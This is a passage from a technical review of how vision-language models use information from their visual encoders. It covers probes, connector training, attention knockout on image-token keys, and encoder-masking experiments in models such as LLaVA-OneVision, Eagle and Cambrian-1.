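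Language models underuse visual information from several encoders. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well models judge the slant of a textured surface. Linear probes recovered the slant from the vision modules of four models, which use CLIP, SigLIP, Qwen's encoder and discrete codes. The paper attributes the models' errors to the connection between vision and language. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. Masking that directs the model to those parts raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL without any training. The pattern is qualitatively similar across encoders, but these models also differ in their language models and training.

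Whether a better encoder improves the full model depends on how developers connect it. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared CLIP with a larger DFN encoder, which recognises objects better when used on its own. When the connector was not first trained separately, the larger encoder raised scores on fine distinctions by 2.8 points but lowered general scores by 2.5. When it was, the larger encoder raised fine-distinction scores by 4.5 points and general scores by 1.2.

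Training made a much larger difference in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026). A model that combined DINOv2 with SigLIP scored an average of 15.4 at locating objects after ordinary training and 64.4 after stabilised training. Both versions started from the same encoders at the same resolution, so the encoders' pretraining can't explain the 49-point difference.

### Where Fu and colleagues locate the fault

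Fu and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. The first was that information disappears as it passes through the model. To test this, they repeated four of the readouts on the connector's output and at every layer of the language model, and the scores mostly did not drop. DINOv2's results on object affordance and art style fell sharply, but only at the last layer.

The second was that the models misunderstood the prompt. The researchers placed 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors before it and tuned them on 1,000 examples of each task. This helped only slightly.

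Finally, they tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model separately. Tuning the language model gave the highest accuracy on most tasks and drew more attention to the marked points. They conclude that the language model's use of visual information is the bottleneck. As further evidence, they compared how often each model chose each letter, $p(a)$, with how often that letter was right, $q(a)$:

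$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

For semantic correspondence, tuning the language model reduced this distance from 0.337 to 0.078, while tuning either of the other parts raised it to about 0.39. The distance is weak evidence of how the model uses images, because a model that picked letters at random in the right proportions would score close to zero.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence, but fixing a failure by tuning the language model doesn't prove that the language model caused it. Tuning may have trained the language model to use vectors that a better connector would have converted into a form it could already use.

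The comparison between a readout and a full model also favors the readout. For the correspondence tasks, the readout needs no training, but the researchers supply the locations of the points and the calculation to make. The language model has to work out both from a sentence and a picture. For depth, the readout had been trained on depth maps. All the tasks except depth involve several pictures, whereas conversations in LLaVA-1.5's training data contain at most one, so the models may never have learned to compare pictures. That would be a narrower failing than ignoring visual information. The small benefit from prompt tuning suggests only that unclear instructions aren't the whole problem.

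Trained readouts need to be checked because they can fit accidental patterns when examples are few. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probes 14 frozen encoders and compares each score with the scores of 1,000 probes trained on shuffled labels.

Training on the task can recover at least some of the loss. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, a model trained directly on the slant task did reasonably well. LLaVA-OneVision, which was trained on multiple images and video, correctly answered 36 per cent of Liu and colleagues' questions on semantic correspondence, while the readout from its own vectors got 41 per cent. That 5-point gap is much smaller than the 31-point gap for DINOv2, although the questions and readouts differ.

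### Keys and values of the image tokens

An image token supplies a key and a value at every attention head. How well the key matches a text position's query determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is the content the text position receives. Values are therefore closer to what the language model can use than the full states are. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has 28 layers with four sets of keys and values in each, or 112 in total.

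Liu and colleagues tried six tasks on every set of values, mostly without training. They compared the best set with the connector's output and with the original SigLIP, from which the model's developers had started:

| Task | Connector's output | Best set of values | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining the same object in several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
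| Outlining a named kind of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining a described object | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points on two objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The original SigLIP beat the connector's output on all six tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to SigLIP's further training inside the model. But the connector could also be responsible, because they measured the trained encoder's output only after it had passed through the connector. Choosing the best of 112 sets also gives the values an advantage.

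Performance at outlining objects rose through the first half of the network, peaked around layers 14 to 18 and then fell. Matching improved sharply at layers 7 to 10 and declined afterwards. Outlining follows a similar curve in Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder but a closely related language model. Fu and colleagues found less decline across layers, perhaps because they read whole states rather than values. A value is a much narrower projection of a state, so a head in a late layer may stop passing on information that the state still contains.

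The keys led to an intervention. Across 1,000 photographs, 42 of the 112 sets of keys hardly varied, so they direct attention to much the same positions whatever the picture shows. Using attention knockout, the researchers stopped text from attending to the image through these keys. The F1 scores on POPE, the test for absent objects, were:

| Layers with blocked keys | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
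|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| Early | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Middle | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Late | 81.2 | 89.2 |

Blocking the late keys that don't vary with the picture improved both models. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking the same number of late keys that do vary lowered the score to 77.4, and blocking a random selection gave 78.6. Some of what the text receives from the image in late layers therefore makes answers worse. Liu and colleagues call it an artefact, similar to the high-norm patches in encoders, though they haven't shown that the two have the same origin.

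The early result is relevant to the absorption layers. All 16 sets of keys in LLaVA-OneVision's first four layers are of the unvarying kind, so the early block completely cut the text off from the image in those layers. The large drop resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP where LLaVA-OneVision uses SigLIP. The block also covered four sets in the next four layers, so the first four layers may not account for the whole drop.

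Text placed before the image can change the image tokens' values, because those tokens can then attend to the text. In night-time motorway scenes, stating the time of day and the type of road raised the score for outlining objects from 63.4 to 68.2. Describing the wrong scene lowered it to 62.1. On three other tests, relevant text added less than 1 point.

To estimate how much information goes unused, Liu and colleagues counted the questions that were answered correctly from the values but wrongly by the model. These made up 33.3 per cent of the art-style questions. This figure includes lucky guesses, since random guessing would get half of the 46.2 per cent that the model missed right, or 23.1 per cent of all questions. The 27-point difference in overall accuracy is a better estimate.

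### Removing one of several encoders

A model with several encoders allows another test, in which researchers switch one off and measure the loss. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, did this for every subset of encoders in eight finished models, replacing the missing outputs with zeros. They define an encoder's contribution as

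$$u(E) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{without } E}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{all}}}$$

Eagle-X5 7B has five encoders. With the best choice of encoders to keep, its scores on Cambrian-1's four groups of benchmarks declined slowly at first:

| Encoders kept | General | Knowledge | OCR and chart | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.8 | 54.8 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 and ConvNeXt | 69.0 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
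| EVA-02 | 64.6 | 47.7 | 10.7 | 62.8 |
| None | 31.9 | 43.7 | 7.5 | 46.7 |

Wang and colleagues state that single-encoder versions of Eagle keep at least 90 per cent of the full score on benchmarks other than text and charts. Their tables contradict this for the knowledge benchmarks, where Eagle-X5 kept 87 per cent with one encoder and Eagle-X4 8B Plus kept 83 per cent. These percentages include points the model scores without any visual input. All five encoders together added 11.1 points to the knowledge score, and EVA-02 alone kept 4.0 of them.

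The decline can be abrupt, depending on which encoders are turned off. When Eagle-X4 8B Plus lost only EVA-02, its general score fell from 66.5 to 11.0, below the 25.6 it scored with all four encoders off. Three working encoders can't provide less visual information than none, so the unfamiliar input itself must have disrupted the model.

Replacing encoder outputs with zeros may also explain the collapse on text. With only EVA-02 active, Eagle-X4 8B Plus scored 10.7 on TextVQA when the other encoders' outputs were replaced with zeros, but 66.0 when they were replaced with their mean values. The full model scored 66.3. The mean values are unlikely to convey written text, so EVA-02 probably supplies nearly all the information the model needs to read text. The large contributions that Wang and colleagues report for some encoders on text therefore depend partly on how they removed the others.

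A model may use an encoder even when that encoder's contribution is small. In Cambrian-1 13B, removing CLIP lowered the general score by 2.1 points and removing SigLIP lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 8.9, so either encoder can largely replace the other. Negative contributions, where removing an encoder raises the score, may be specific to one trained model. Removing SigLIP raised the vision-centric score of Cambrian-1 8B from 56.7 to 65.8, but lowered it by more than 1 point in the 3B version and by 1 point in the 13B version.

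Masking tests which encoders a finished model relies on, whereas an encoder swap tests what a model can learn to use when it trains with a different encoder from the start. The two tests can give very different results, as they did for DINOv2. With only DINOv2 active, Cambrian-1 8B scored 26.5 on general questions, barely above the 23.3 it scored with no encoder. But when Tong and colleagues trained models with a single encoder, DINOv2 came within 7 points of CLIP on the same group of benchmarks.

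Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Eagle-X5 with fewer encoders. With EVA-02 alone, the newly trained model averaged 51.6, compared with 46.5 for the masked one. With EVA-02 and ConvNeXt, the trained model averaged 61.0 and the masked one 62.5. Masking can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a model trained with fewer encoders would do.
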